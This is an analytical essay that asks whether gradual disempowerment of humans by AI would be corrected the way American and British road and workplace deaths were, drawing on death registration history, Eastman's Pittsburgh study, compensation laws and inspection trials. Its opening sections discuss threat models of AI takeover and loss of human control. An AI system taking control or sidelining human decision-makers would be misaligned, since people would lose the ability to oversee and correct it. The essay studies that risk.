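# Slow-Onset Harms That Incremental Reform Corrected, and Whether AI-Driven Disempowerment Would Be Corrected Too

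## The argument from corrected harms and how to test it

Some harms build up over decades through many small events, and several of the worst have since become much rarer, including road deaths in the United States. In 1972, the deadliest year on record, crashes killed about 54,600 people, a little over four for every 100 million miles driven. For 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026) estimates about 36,600 deaths, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles. Workplace deaths, smoking, city smoke and leaded gasoline have broadly similar histories in many rich countries, with decades of damage followed by a long run of laws, taxes, technical standards and lawsuits, and a steep decline.

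Some people see in this record a reason for confidence about artificial intelligence (AI). The danger in question is that humans could lose influence over economies, governments and cultures bit by bit, as AI systems take over work and decisions that used to need people. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment. The argument for confidence runs as follows:

1. A harm that builds up slowly leaves people time to notice it.
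2. Societies that noticed earlier slow harms corrected them step by step.
3. Disempowerment by AI would also be slow.
4. So societies would probably notice it and correct it.

The term comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which contrasts it with the more familiar picture of an AI system suddenly seizing control. In that account, disempowerment can happen without any AI system planning it. Companies, governments and audiences each choose the AI alternative because it competes better, and institutions that no longer depend on people have less reason to serve them. The result might look pleasant for a long time, because people could stay wealthy in a fast-growing economy while their choices steered less and less of it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that delegating tasks is not enough to count as disempowerment,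 since people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. They reserve the term "permanent disempowerment" for a loss of influence with no realistic way back. Unlike the harms it is being compared with, a change in who decides does not show up in death records.

### Support for the premises, and doubts about them

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, states the argument most directly. It suggests that by the time an AI takeover or an AI-enabled coup became apparent, it might be too late to respond, whereas gradual disempowerment would be visible as it happened. People could therefore come to understand it better and respond more effectively than they could today, perhaps with help from powerful AI. The notes' practical conclusion is that work on the problem can wait.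 If the argument is wrong, people who accept it may lose the years in which the problem was easiest to handle.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* likewise argues that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do) would give people and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. OpenAI applies this idea in *How we think about safety and alignment*, which says the company releases each system partly to learn how to make the next one safe.

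People might not notice a slow harm even when they have time to, though. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans would "not necessarily" see what was happening and coordinate to stop it, partly because economic growth could mask the shift in economic power. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a similar worry that small decreases in human control within armed forces might go unnoticed until people had already ceded authority.

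Jason Crawford, who writes on the history of technology, states the premise about past corrections in a general form. In *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve*, he lists pollution, accidents, radiation, carcinogens and "rogue AI" together as harms that come with progress. In the subtitle of another chapter of the same book, *Problem-solving is fundamental to human nature*, he credits deliberate invention with solving humanity's hardest challenges and adds, "The future will be no different."

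The record also contains a good deal of delay. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) covers nine historical hazards, including lead in petrol and second-hand tobacco smoke. It finds that there was more than enough evidence to act much earlier, and that the businesses concerned were slow and sometimes obstructive. These cases show that years can pass between noticing a harm and correcting it, but they cannot show how common such delay is, because the agency mostly studied cases in which warnings existed and nobody acted.

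Researchers disagree about whether the change would be slow. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a "normal technology" comparable to electricity and expect its large effects to take decades. They note that electric dynamos did not show up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around them. They expect a similar lag for AI and think governments can regulate new high-stakes uses as they arise. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on Kulveit and colleagues, interprets their "gradual" as gradual compared with a sudden takeover, which is a much weaker claim than change over decades.

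AI systems' abilities are not changing slowly. In November 2025, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* described systems that could do software tasks that take a person more than an hour. Ten months later, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief of global affairs, reported in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that AI agents could do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. He also warned that the window for safeguards is closing before AI outpaces the institutions responsible for governing it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they expect slow effects because adoption is slow, whatever happens to abilities, so a breakthrough is not evidence against their view.

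That reply seems fair as far as it goes, but it leaves out that the earlier reforms were slow too. The speed of the harm matters *relative to the speed of the reform*. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* gives the example of the spindle, which took almost 120 years to spread outside Europe. That pace gave regulation time to catch up, and the essay argues that AI is unlikely to do the same. Most people would call a loss of influence over ten or fifteen years gradual, but it could be complete before a reform at the historical pace had properly begun.

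Kulveit and colleagues may also be too pessimistic about resistance. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Past encounters with technology make that hard to believe. But Jedlička expects conflict to make the path branch, reverse or jump, which is quite different from orderly, incremental correction.

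### What counts as a corrected harm

A *slow-onset harm* is one that builds up over years or decades, through many small events or long exposure, with no single catastrophe. *Incremental reform* is change in limited steps, where reformers adjust each step using evidence about the last. A *corrected harm* is one whose rate has fallen by at least half, with reform causing a substantial part of the fall. The threshold of one half is a convention, useful mainly for excluding small or temporary dips.

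The clause about reform is the hardest to satisfy, because rates fall for many reasons. The latest American road figures are an example. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* reports a 6.7% drop in deaths alongside the department's own measures, including stronger partnerships with law enforcement and a crackdown on unqualified truck drivers. But the agency's statistics show a decline in every quarter since the second quarter of 2022, and eleven of the fifteen declines up to the end of 2025 came before the present administration took office. These declines only brought deaths back to about their 2019 level, so part of the fall may be the reversal of a rise during the pandemic. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) adds a sixteenth decline, with an estimated 7,770 deaths in the first quarter of 2026. The department's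 measures may well have helped, since the 2025 drop would be the fifth largest, in percentage terms, in a series that goes back to 1975, but it is impossible to tell from the fall alone how much they helped.

### Five ideas the checks rely on

A *count* is the number of people harmed, and a *rate* divides that number by some measure of exposure. Suppose a town has 10 road deaths in a year over 100 million miles of driving, and 12 deaths thirty years later over 400 million miles. The count has risen by a fifth, while the rate per mile has fallen by 70%. If the population has not changed, the rate per resident has also risen by a fifth, so whether a harm looks corrected can depend on the divisor. For American roads since 1972, the count is down by about a third, the rate per resident by a little under 60% and the rate per mile by about three quarters.

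*Latency* is the time between exposure to a cause and the appearance of the harm. It hides the harm while exposure is growing and later hides the benefit of stopping. For example, if a factory starts using a solvent in 1950 that causes a disease twenty years after exposure, nobody falls ill until 1970. If the factory stops using the solvent in 1975, new cases keep appearing until 1995, and an inspector who visits in 1985 will think the reform has failed.

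A *counterfactual* is an estimate of what would have happened without the reform. Suppose a disease kills 1,000 people a year in some country, and deaths are already falling by 2% a year when parliament passes a health law. Ten years later, the disease kills 700 a year. If the old trend had continued, it would have killed about 817, so the law accounts for roughly 117 of the 300 fewer annual deaths. This estimate depends on the assumption that the trend would have continued. If the easy gains were already running out, deaths without the law would have been higher than 817, and the law prevented more than 117 deaths that year.

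*Confounding* occurs when something else that affects the harm changes alongside the reform, and observers credit the reform with both effects. Suppose a city bans coal stoves in the same winter that its steel mill closes, and its smoke falls by 50%. A similar city nearby also loses its mill but keeps its stoves, and its smoke falls by 40%. By that comparison, the ban accounts for about ten of the fifty percentage points. That estimate depends heavily on how similar the two cities are, and much of the argument over any reform's effect is about finding a fair comparison.

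The last distinction is between identifiable and statistical victims. An *identifiable victim* is someone whom others can name and whose harm they can trace to its cause. A *statistical victim* is someone whose harm shows up only as a raised rate in a population. Suppose an explosion at a chemical plant kills three workers, and everyone in town knows their names. The plant's ordinary fumes also raise the number of cancers in the town from 100 a year to 110. The fumes harm more people each year than the explosion did, but no doctor can say which 10 of the 110 patients would otherwise have stayed well. No family can be sure that the fumes caused its relative's cancer, and a court that requires proof in the individual case may never get it.

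### The checks in order

The argument has to survive seven checks, and a failure does different damage at each.

1. Did anyone count the harm, and when did the counting start? If counts came late, or only after people already suspected the cause, then slowness does not by itself lead to notice. The first premise would need an extra condition, that somebody is keeping records of the right thing.

2. What did reformers do? The argument needs limited steps that people adjusted as evidence came in. A harm that ended through one sweeping ban, or through a disaster that forced the issue, may still be a success, but it is weak evidence for step-by-step correction.

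3. How much of the fall did reform cause? If richer households, better medicine or new machines would have brought most of it anyway, the case drops off the list of corrected harms. The second premise can lose one or two cases this way. It can't lose most of them.

4. What did delay cost? A high toll does not refute the argument, since a harm that people correct late is still a corrected harm. It does change how much comfort anyone should take from the word. For a harm that becomes irreversible past some point, as Kulveit and colleagues believe disempowerment would, a delay of the usual length could be enough to defeat correction altogether.

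5. Which slow harms did societies fail to correct? A list of successes cannot supply a probability, because the failures are missing from it (statisticians call the resulting error survivorship bias). If the failures turn out to be numerous, the "probably" in the conclusion has to become "sometimes".

6. Which conditions separate the corrected harms from the others? Without a recognizable pattern, the record offers at best a rough frequency of success, and no way of telling which group a new harm belongs to.

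7. Would disempowerment by AI meet those conditions? This depends on whether anyone could measure the loss and trace it to a cause, and on whether people could still oppose and reverse it. Failure here would be the most serious. Every historical claim in the argument could be true and the conclusion would still not follow, because smoking and car crashes left voters, courts and regulators able to act against them, and a loss of human influence might not.

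## Checking that the harm was counted

People who die of a slow-onset harm mostly die one at a time, and those around them see an accident or an illness. The pattern appears only when somebody collects records of many deaths, sorts them by cause and compares the totals with the number of people exposed. Civil registration of deaths provides some of the data, and special inquiries, permanent registers of one kind of death and health surveys of living people provide much of the rest.

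### Registering deaths and their causes

Officials first collected causes of death to watch for plague. *History of the Statistical Classification of Diseases and Causes of Death* (Moriyama, Loy and Robb-Smith, 2011) traces the practice to fifteenth-century cities in northern Italy, which refused burial until a physician or surgeon had certified the cause. In London, from 1532, women known as searchers viewed each body and reported to the parish clerk, who compiled weekly lists called the Bills of Mortality. Many clerks reported irregularly, and the lists hardly covered areas outside the city walls.

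England began registering deaths nationally in July 1837. The Registrar-General's first annual report (1839) describes a network of 2,193 local registrars, whose books had a column for the cause of death beside the person's sex, age and occupation. Someone present at the death, or else the occupier of the house, had to report it, and such people often knew no medicine. Only about a quarter of the registrars were medical men. The heads of the medical profession therefore asked doctors to leave the household a written note of the cause. The column had room for about ten words, so the note was to name the disease and leave out its history.

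William Farr, who joined the Registrar-General's office in 1839, had to turn these entries into statistics. He complained that doctors used three or four names for one disease and one name for several. His classification had one class for epidemic and contagious diseases, another for sporadic diseases, divided by organ, and a third for deaths by violence. Once the entries were classified, clerks could add them up and compare one district or year with another. Farr's *Letter to the Registrar General on the Causes of Death in England* reported that 440,922 of the 449,656 people who died in 1858 (98%) had left some record of their last illness, "more or less correct". The volume containing his *Letter to the Registrar-General on the Mortality in the Registration Districts* (1875) also has tables of male deaths by age and occupation. Comparing these with the census could show that one trade was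 deadlier than another.

The United States was much slower. Massachusetts passed the first state registration law in 1842, but annual national figures began only in 1900, with ten states and the District of Columbia, and did not cover the whole country until 1933.

### One year of work deaths in Pittsburgh

A registered cause such as "crushed" does not explain why the crane chain broke or who should have inspected it. Finding that out took special inquiries, and one of the most thorough was Crystal Eastman's *Work-Accidents and the Law* (1910). Eastman, a lawyer, studied Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which had about 250,000 wage earners. Its main city, she wrote, "had not even counted its killed and injured".

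Her team started with the coroner's files. For every industrial death from July 1, 1906 to June 30, 1907, they copied out the man's name, age, job, employer and marital status, the circumstances, the witnesses and the verdict. Then they looked for the families, and asked relatives and workmates about the accident, the man's earnings, his dependents and what the employer had paid. More than half of the dead were born abroad, so the staff included an Italian investigator and a Slavic one. Last, they asked employers for their records, but saw them in only about a third of cases. For injuries they used hospital registers, and covered three months because they could not manage a full year.

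They found 526 deaths: 195 in steel, 125 on the railroads, 71 in the mines and 135 in other work. Eastman's rough numbers of workers imply that mining was more dangerous than steel, with about 3.6 deaths per 1,000 workers compared with about 2.8. The hospitals took in 509 injured men in the three months. Eastman learned the outcome for 294 of them, and 76 of those had a serious permanent injury, such as a lost leg or eye. She also stressed that 84% of the dead were forty or younger, but this is less significant than it sounds, because most deaths in a young workforce will be of young people even in a safe trade.

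Almost every Pittsburgh manager Eastman met told her that about 95% of accidents were due to the carelessness of the man who got hurt. She had enough evidence to judge 377 fatal accidents, which killed 410 people. She attributed each accident to everyone whose act or omission had contributed to it.

| Who contributed to the accident | Accidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the employer or its managers | 113 | 30% |
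| Only the victim or fellow workers | 105 | 28% |
| Both sides | 60 | 16% |
| Neither | 99 | 26% |

Eastman found that the victim bore some responsibility in 132 of the 410 deaths and sole responsibility in 68. Of the 132, she attributed 22 to ignorance of the job, 13 to extreme youth, 8 to drink and 4 to physical weakness, which left 85 cases of actual carelessness. One of the dead was a boy of fourteen whose foreman regularly let him adjust the belt on a moving shaft. His employer's office wrote that the shaft was more than eight feet above the floor, "so accident must have been due to carelessness."

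These figures are uncertain, and Eastman presented them as indications rather than proof. Most of the witnesses at inquests worked for the company and were safest blaming the dead man, so the victims' share may be too high. On the other hand, she blamed the employer for every broken chain, including those that no inspection would have caught, so the employers' share may be too high as well. But no reasonable reclassification would produce the 95% figure. Nobody was at fault in 26% of the accidents, so blaming workers for all the rest would give only 74%.

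Pennsylvania had an official count, because the law required factories to report serious accidents. The state's factory inspector recorded 295 fatal accidents in the whole state in 1907. Eastman found 260 deaths in the industrial establishments of one county over twelve months, half of which fell in 1907.

### Registers and surveys

To see whether anything has improved since a one-year inquiry, researchers need a register that staff fill in the same way every year. NHTSA has run such a register for American roads, the Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS), since 1975. It covers every crash on a public road that kills someone within 30 days. Analysts in each state combine the police report with death certificates, coroners' reports, driver and vehicle files and highway records, and code well over a hundred items, including the time and place, the type of vehicle, seat-belt use and alcohol.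 Researchers can use these details to test whether belted drivers die less often in similar crashes, which they couldn't do with only the total number of deaths.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has kept the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries since 1992. Its staff search death certificates, workers' compensation claims, safety inspectors' reports, police records and news stories for work-related deaths. Where possible, they confirm with at least two independent documents that the person was at work. They record the person's job, industry and employment status, and the event and equipment involved.

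Several sources together find more deaths than the best single one. Suppose 100 people die at work in a state, death certificates identify 80 of them and compensation claims identify 60. If the two sources are independent, 48 people will be in both, and together the sources find 80 + 60 − 48 = 92. The overlap also lets us estimate how many are missing. Claims identified 48 of the 80 people on the certificates, or 60%, so the 60 people with claims are probably about 60% of everyone, which gives a total of 100. This works badly when the sources miss the same people. A self-employed roofer, for example, may have no compensation claim and a death certificate that omits that he was working. Eastman's inquiry had a similar weakness, since she used families and employers to describe deaths but relied on the coroner alone to find them.

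Unlike these methods, health surveys can detect a harm before it kills or injures. In the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, staff examine a sample of the population and take blood, which is how Americans learned how much lead was in their blood. Interview surveys similarly measure smoking.

### What the counts miss

The largest gap in these counts is probably deaths that occur long after the exposure that caused them. Eastman counted accidents, and the modern workplace census also leaves out nearly all illness, so a man who dies of lung disease thirty years after breathing dust at work appears in neither. Researchers have to estimate such deaths, either from animal experiments or by comparing death rates in groups with more and less exposure.

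Some counts leave out whole groups. In 1907, Pennsylvania did not require accident reports for linemen, gas workers, structural ironworkers, carpenters or painters. Eastman's injury figures also leave out workers whose families nursed them at home.

A common harm can also lack a category of its own. Rickets deformed the bones of many British children in the nineteenth century. A commentary printed in 2003 with the physician John Snow's *On the adulteration of bread as a cause of rickets* describes rickets as a hidden disease, because it seldom killed and did not appear among the certified causes of death. Classification can also obscure the toll of fatal diseases. Moriyama and colleagues recount that Marc d'Espine of Geneva objected to Farr's division by organ because it would scatter tuberculosis and syphilis over several headings, so that no single line showed their full toll. Farr also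 gave no separate heading to diseases that were rare in England, as new diseases are at first. A loss of human influence to AI has no agreed category or measure yet, so it is more like rickets than car crashes.

### Whether counting came before reform

In English sanitary reform, the harm was counted before it was corrected. Edwin Chadwick's *General Report on the Sanatory Condition of the Labouring Population* (1842) opened with the new death registration figures for 1838. Epidemic, endemic and contagious diseases had killed 56,461 people that year, about as many as lived in Westmorland, and Chadwick held that most of these deaths were preventable. The committee that had commissioned the report disowned him, but *Updating Edwin Chadwick's seminal work on geographical inequalities by occupation* credits the report with laying the groundwork for the Public Health Act of 1848, which came eleven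 years after registration began.

Pennsylvania, by contrast, passed a reform before it had a good count of the harm. The state already required guards on belts, gears and shafts when Eastman arrived, yet she found that belts had caught and killed eleven men in the county in a single year. Because its count was so poor, the state had little chance of noticing that the law was failing. Private counting sometimes worked better. The Department of Labor's *Progressive Era Investigations* lists centralized accident records among the reasons U.S. Steel started safety programs before Eastman's inquiry, since the records showed the company how large its problem was.

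FARS began nine years after Congress passed the main federal road safety laws, and the workplace census began 22 years after the Occupational Safety and Health Act. It was already well known by then that roads and factories killed people, so these two modern registers have mostly helped reformers see which measures work.

The decisive records often existed for some other purpose. Coroners, for example, needed a verdict on each body. Moriyama and colleagues describe cause-of-death statistics as mainly a by-product of registration laws meant to prevent the illegal disposal of remains, and officials discovered what the London smog of 1952 had done by comparing ordinary death registrations. So the first premise of the argument for confidence does need its extra condition about records, because in these cases people noticed the harm through records that somebody was already keeping.

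### Changes in the United States since 2025

Governments can also stop counting a harm. In April 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services sent layoff notices to the childhood lead poisoning team and the Office on Smoking and Health at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and to most of the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which studies workplace hazards. The department withdrew the lead team's notices that June. It brought back some of the workplace researchers in May 2025 and hundreds more in January 2026, but neither reversal covered the smoking office.

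The changes at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concern harms that nobody can count directly. Since 1985, its Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS) had handled the first two steps of a risk assessment, which are assessing whether a chemical causes disease and how the risk rises with the dose. Other EPA offices then estimated people's exposure and the overall risk. In January 2025, more than 80 industry groups asked EPA to stop relying on IRIS assessments, according to Inside Climate News' *Dismantling of EPA’s Scientific Research Arm Fulfills Key Chemical Industry Goal*. EPA announced in July that it would dismantle the research office that housed IRIS, and the reorganization formally began on September 22, 2025, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Eliminated Office of Research and Development* (2026). On April 27, 2026, EPA's deputy administrator,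 Fotouhi (2026), gave all such work to the offices that write the regulations in *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments*.

Fotouhi argues that IRIS combined so many cautious assumptions that some of its "safe" levels fell below what occurs in nature. His example is ethylene oxide, a gas that sterilizes medical equipment. Critics say the IRIS value is at least 10,000 times lower than the level the human body produces naturally, although the two modeling choices that EPA has quantified account for at most a factor of five. He also complains, reasonably, that regulators lost time reconciling IRIS values with their own statutes, which delayed some protections. But EPA created IRIS so that its offices would stop reaching different conclusions about the same chemical, and they may now start again. The existing assessments stay public, with a disclaimer, and Fotouhi has told the offices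 to review past decisions that used them. EPA told ProPublica that any change to a permit or standard would still require public participation.

EPA has also changed how it counts the harm from fine particles, which are 2.5 micrometers across or smaller. Doctors don't list these particles on death certificates, so EPA's analysts used to estimate how many early deaths a rule would prevent, give each a dollar value and compare the total with the rule's cost. In an invented example, a rule that costs $300 million and prevents 50 deaths passes if each death is valued at $10 million, because the benefit is $500 million. In a January 2026 rule on combustion turbines, EPA dropped the dollar value for fine particles and ozone. Its reason, quoted in The Regulatory Review's *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles* (2026), was that past practice gave the public "a false sense of precision".

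EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, replied to critics that the agency "will still be considering lives saved" (ABC News, 2026), and EPA says it may return to dollar values once it trusts the modeling. W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who helped develop the government's method of valuing such risks, told Newsday that a zero value for expected lives saved was unprecedented. Zeldin's reply and Viscusi's objection are compatible, because an official can consider deaths without entering them in the calculation. The uncertainty EPA cites is real, but analysts usually handle uncertainty by giving a range. As long as a rule's costs stay in dollars, leaving the benefit blank makes the rule look worse than even a low estimate would.

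## Workplace deaths: making employers pay

Accidents at work now kill Americans at roughly a twentieth of the 1913 rate. The table's figures up to 1997 come from *Achievements in Public Health, 1900-1999*, a review by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Those for 2015 and 2024 come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fatal work injuries down in 2024* (2026).

| Year | Method of counting | Deaths | Deaths per 100,000 workers |
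|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Bureau of Labor Statistics estimate | about 23,000 | 61 |
| 1933 | National Safety Council, accidents only | 14,500 | 37 |
| 1997 | National Safety Council, accidents only | 5,100 | 4 |
| 1980 | Death certificates | 7,405 | 7.5 |
| 1995 | Death certificates | 5,314 | 4.3 |
| 2015 | Fatality census, rate based on hours worked | 4,836 | 3.4 |
| 2024 | Fatality census, rate based on hours worked | 5,070 | 3.3 |

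A change in counting method could easily hide or mimic the effect of a single law, though none could explain a fall from 61 to 3.3. For 1992 to 1997, death certificates yield 31,643 deaths and the fatality census 37,023, so switching from certificates to the census raises the count by 17%. Some older figures are less reliable, because in 1939 the Bureau of Labor Statistics began to rely on voluntary reports from employers. Fewer than a third of the construction firms it sampled in 1948–49 gave it usable figures on deaths. According to *Fewer Injuries, Fewer Counters* (Gelman, 2026), the Bureau has postponed the census for 2025 because data from a key source did not arrive on time, and has set no new date.

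In Britain, about 4,400 employees a year died at work in the early 1900s, according to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator. HSE's latest figures show 495 worker deaths in 1981 and 126 in 2025/26, or 0.37 per 100,000 workers. The older figures leave out the self-employed, because employers had to report only employees' deaths before 1981. The reported British rate is about nine times lower than the American one, partly because HSE leaves out most road accidents, which the American census includes. The American rate has barely moved since 2015, and HSE's *124 workers killed in work-related accidents in 2024/25 (RIDDOR)* describes the British rate as broadly flat over the last decade or so.

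### How compensation laws put a price on a death

Before about 1910, an American worker who got hurt had to show that the employer had been negligent. Even then, the economic historian Price Fishback explains, the employer owed nothing if the worker had known of the danger when he took the job, if a fellow worker had caused the accident, or if the worker's own carelessness had contributed to it. About half of the families of men killed at work received some money, and those who did got about a year's income on average. A death therefore cost an employer about half a year's pay on average. Aldrich, in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, argues that American industry developed its methods with little thought for safety because accidents were so cheap.

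Workers' compensation laws required employers, usually through an insurer, to pay a fixed share of wages for almost any injury that arose from the job, regardless of fault. Forty-three states passed such laws between 1911 and 1921, which is quick for a reform of this size. Fishback argues that this happened because nearly everyone involved expected to gain. Workers would get more money, employers could stop worrying about large jury awards, and insurers would sell more policies. Employers also recovered part of the cost by paying non-union workers less. The disputes were mostly over how generous the benefits should be and whether the state should sell insurance.

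New Jersey's 1911 law gave a dead worker's family 45% of his wage for up to 300 weeks, or nearly six years. At the average national wage of $14.83 a week, that was $6.67 a week. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*, value these payments at $1,840 as a lump sum, or about two and a half years' earnings. They estimate that an insurer could expect to pay out $8.81 a year per worker for accidents of all kinds.

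An invented factory with 1,000 such workers would pay a premium of $8,810 a year, leaving aside the insurer's overheads and profit. Putting guards on the machines would cost the owner $1,000 a year and prevent one death a year. The insurer's expected payments would fall by $1,840 and the premium would drop to $6,970, leaving the owner $840 a year better off. Under negligence law, the same death would have cost the owner about $370 on average, so he would have lost $630 a year by installing the guards.

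This works only if the insurer adjusts the premium to the factory's own accident record, a practice called experience rating. If every factory in the trade pays the same rate, the owner pays the full cost of the guards but shares the savings with all his competitors. Aldrich reports that small companies' premiums hardly depended on their accidents, and that the laws had little effect on these companies.

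### Whether the laws made work safer

Large companies acted as though accidents had become expensive. Aldrich describes how they guarded machines, set up safety departments and, in 1913, founded the National Safety Council to share information. The death rate in steelmaking fell by about two thirds between 1910–1913 and 1937–1939. But in the same decades electric motors replaced many of the belts and shafts that had killed men in the Pittsburgh that Eastman studied, and workers changed jobs less often, so fewer of them were new to the machines. Both changes would have prevented accidents without any law.

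Comparing states that passed their laws in different years gives a better test, and Fishback and Kantor review several such studies. The economist James Chelius used death certificates from 26 states between 1900 and 1940 to measure deaths in machinery accidents. He found that compensation laws reduced these deaths, after allowing for each state's safety regulations. David Buffum later reanalyzed the same data with more control variables. Some versions of his analysis showed the same reduction, but in others the effect was smaller and he could not rule out that it was zero. The laws probably made factories somewhat safer, but the evidence is not strong.

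Coal mining deaths went up under compensation laws. Fishback compared 23 coal states from 1903 to 1930, controlling for mining regulations, coal prices, cutting machines and strikes, and found that compensation laws were associated with a 28% higher death rate. Buffum, with a slightly different sample, found 19%. Fishback and Kantor explain this by moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. A miner worked in a separate "room", often far from any supervisor. He was paid by the ton, and could load more coal if he put off setting new roof props. Under negligence law, a careless miner could expect little or nothing after a roof fall, but compensation paid him regardless. Mine owners had a reason to stop him, but paying for deaths was cheaper than supervising miners closely. A mine foreman needed a day to visit sixty miners, while a factory foreman could see sixty men in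 two hours.

Fishback and Kantor agree that moral hazard should be weakest for fatal accidents, since a miner is unlikely to risk his life because his widow would get a pension. But they point out that the same shortcut can end in a sprained ankle or in death, so a miner who accepts more small risks also runs a greater risk of being killed. They also allow that better reporting of deaths may account for some of the rise. If their explanation is right, making employers pay reduces deaths where employers can prevent the accidents cheaply, but can increase them where only the worker can do so.

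Evidence from later decades is also mixed. Moore and Viscusi (1990), cited by Fishback and Kantor, found that workers' compensation lowers the rate of fatal accidents, but most modern studies find that more generous benefits raise the rate of nonfatal injuries. Some of that increase may be only in reporting, because higher benefits give workers more reason to report injuries.

### Mine inspection and general safety laws

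Governments also regulated mines directly, though slowly and often after a disaster. In December 1907 an explosion at Monongah, West Virginia, killed at least 362 men and boys, and in 1910 Congress created the Bureau of Mines. The Bureau could do research but could not force mine owners to do anything. Even so, mines adopted better ventilation and safer explosives, and began covering coal dust with rock dust to stop it from igniting. Explosions killed an average of 477 miners a year in 1906–1910 and fewer than 3 a year in 1991–1995. Federal inspectors gained the right to enter mines only in 1941, after six explosions killed 276 men in 1940. According to Allen, they could not order miners out of a dangerous mine until 1952.

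The Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act of 1969 set mandatory standards for all coal mines and gave inspectors much stronger powers. CDC reports that the death rate in coal mining then fell by about 50% between 1966–1970 and 1971–1975. This is one of the better cases for crediting a law, because coal's injury rate had hardly changed in the previous decade, going from 43.4 per million hours in 1960 to 42.6 in 1970, according to Aldrich. Companies were also moving from underground to surface mining, which is safer, but they had been doing so for decades, so that shift alone seems unlikely to have suddenly halved the death rate.

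Congress modeled the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 on the coal law. The Act let the federal government set and enforce standards for most of the country's workers. *The job safety law of 1970* (1981) recounts that President Johnson had failed to get a similar law in 1968. Injury rates in manufacturing had risen by about a quarter during the 1960s, which added to the pressure for a law. The Act's effect is difficult to isolate because it applied almost everywhere at once, leaving few similar workplaces outside it for comparison. Aldrich judges that the new agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), contributed "on balance" to the later decline, and CDC attributes it to a mixture of causes.

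Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 followed a report by a committee under Lord Robens. It replaced separate rules for different kinds of workplace with a general duty on every employer to keep workers safe as far as was reasonably practicable. In *Reflections on Robens*, Spence (2022), a former chief statistician at the Health and Safety Executive, calculates that the rate of fatal injuries fell by 88% between 1974 and 2019/20, or 4.8% a year. Spence also found that the rate was already falling by 3.5% a year before the Act.

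If the death rate in 1974 is set at 100, the earlier decline of 3.5% a year would have brought it to about 20 by 2019/20. It actually fell to about 12. By this estimate, four fifths of the original harm would have disappeared without the Act, but the Act still prevented about 40% of the deaths that would have remained. The estimate is rough, because the 1960s trend may not have lasted another 45 years and older safety laws were already contributing to it. France's rate fell by 84% between 1974 and 2015 and Japan's by 82% between 1979 and 2020, without the British Act. The evidence that the Act helped is stronger for nonfatal injuries, which rose slightly in the 1960s and fell by 4% a year from 1986/87. Spence concludes that the new system contributed to the improvement in safety, without saying how much, and that seems about right.

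### A randomized test of inspections

National trends cannot show what one inspection achieves. Ordinary comparisons of inspected and uninspected workplaces are not much better, because inspectors tend to visit places that have just had an accident or a complaint. These places have unusually many injuries that year and would often have fewer the next year even without an inspection. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that statistical matching of inspected and uninspected workplaces can therefore give highly inaccurate results.

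California offered a way around this because its safety agency chose some workplaces in high-hazard industries for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) paired 409 workplaces inspected this way between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but not chosen. It compared how injuries and business results changed over time in the two groups. Because the selection was random, a difference between the groups is much more likely to have been caused by the inspections.

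Levine (2012) told a House of Representatives committee that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs than the control group. If both figures are right, the average injury at inspected firms cost about 19% less, so inspections may have been especially effective at preventing serious injuries. But a few very expensive claims can greatly change the total cost, so the 9% figure is more reliable. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or the firms' survival.

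The study covered only single-plant firms in one state, so large companies with their own safety departments might respond differently. Levine also told the committee that inspections save employers billions of dollars a year, which assumes that the result holds at many workplaces outside the sample. The study was too small to measure deaths. Even if each of the 409 inspected workplaces had 100 workers, today's American death rate would produce only one or two deaths a year among them. The control firms were subject to the same laws and knew that an inspector might come. The comparison therefore misses any injuries that this threat prevented at those firms, so the whole system of regulation may reduce injuries by more than 9%.

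This makes recent cuts in inspection more worrying. Gelman, a workers' compensation lawyer, reports that the number of federal OSHA inspectors fell from 846 in February 2024 to 736 in June 2025.

### Fewer dangerous jobs, and dangerous jobs elsewhere

A country's workplace death rate can fall without any job becoming safer, if people leave mines for offices. In the late 1960s, about 150 British workers a year died in mining and quarrying, roughly as many as died each year in all British workplaces in the late 2010s.

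Researchers at the Warwick Institute for Employment Research estimated this effect for nonfatal injuries, in work that HSE commissioned and Spence summarizes. They found that people moving into different occupations would by itself have cut the injury rate by about 20% between 1986 and 2003. The rate actually fell by about a third, so changes in the kinds of work people did explain some 60% of the improvement. Safety law directly explains at most the other 40%, which also includes the effects of better machines and management.

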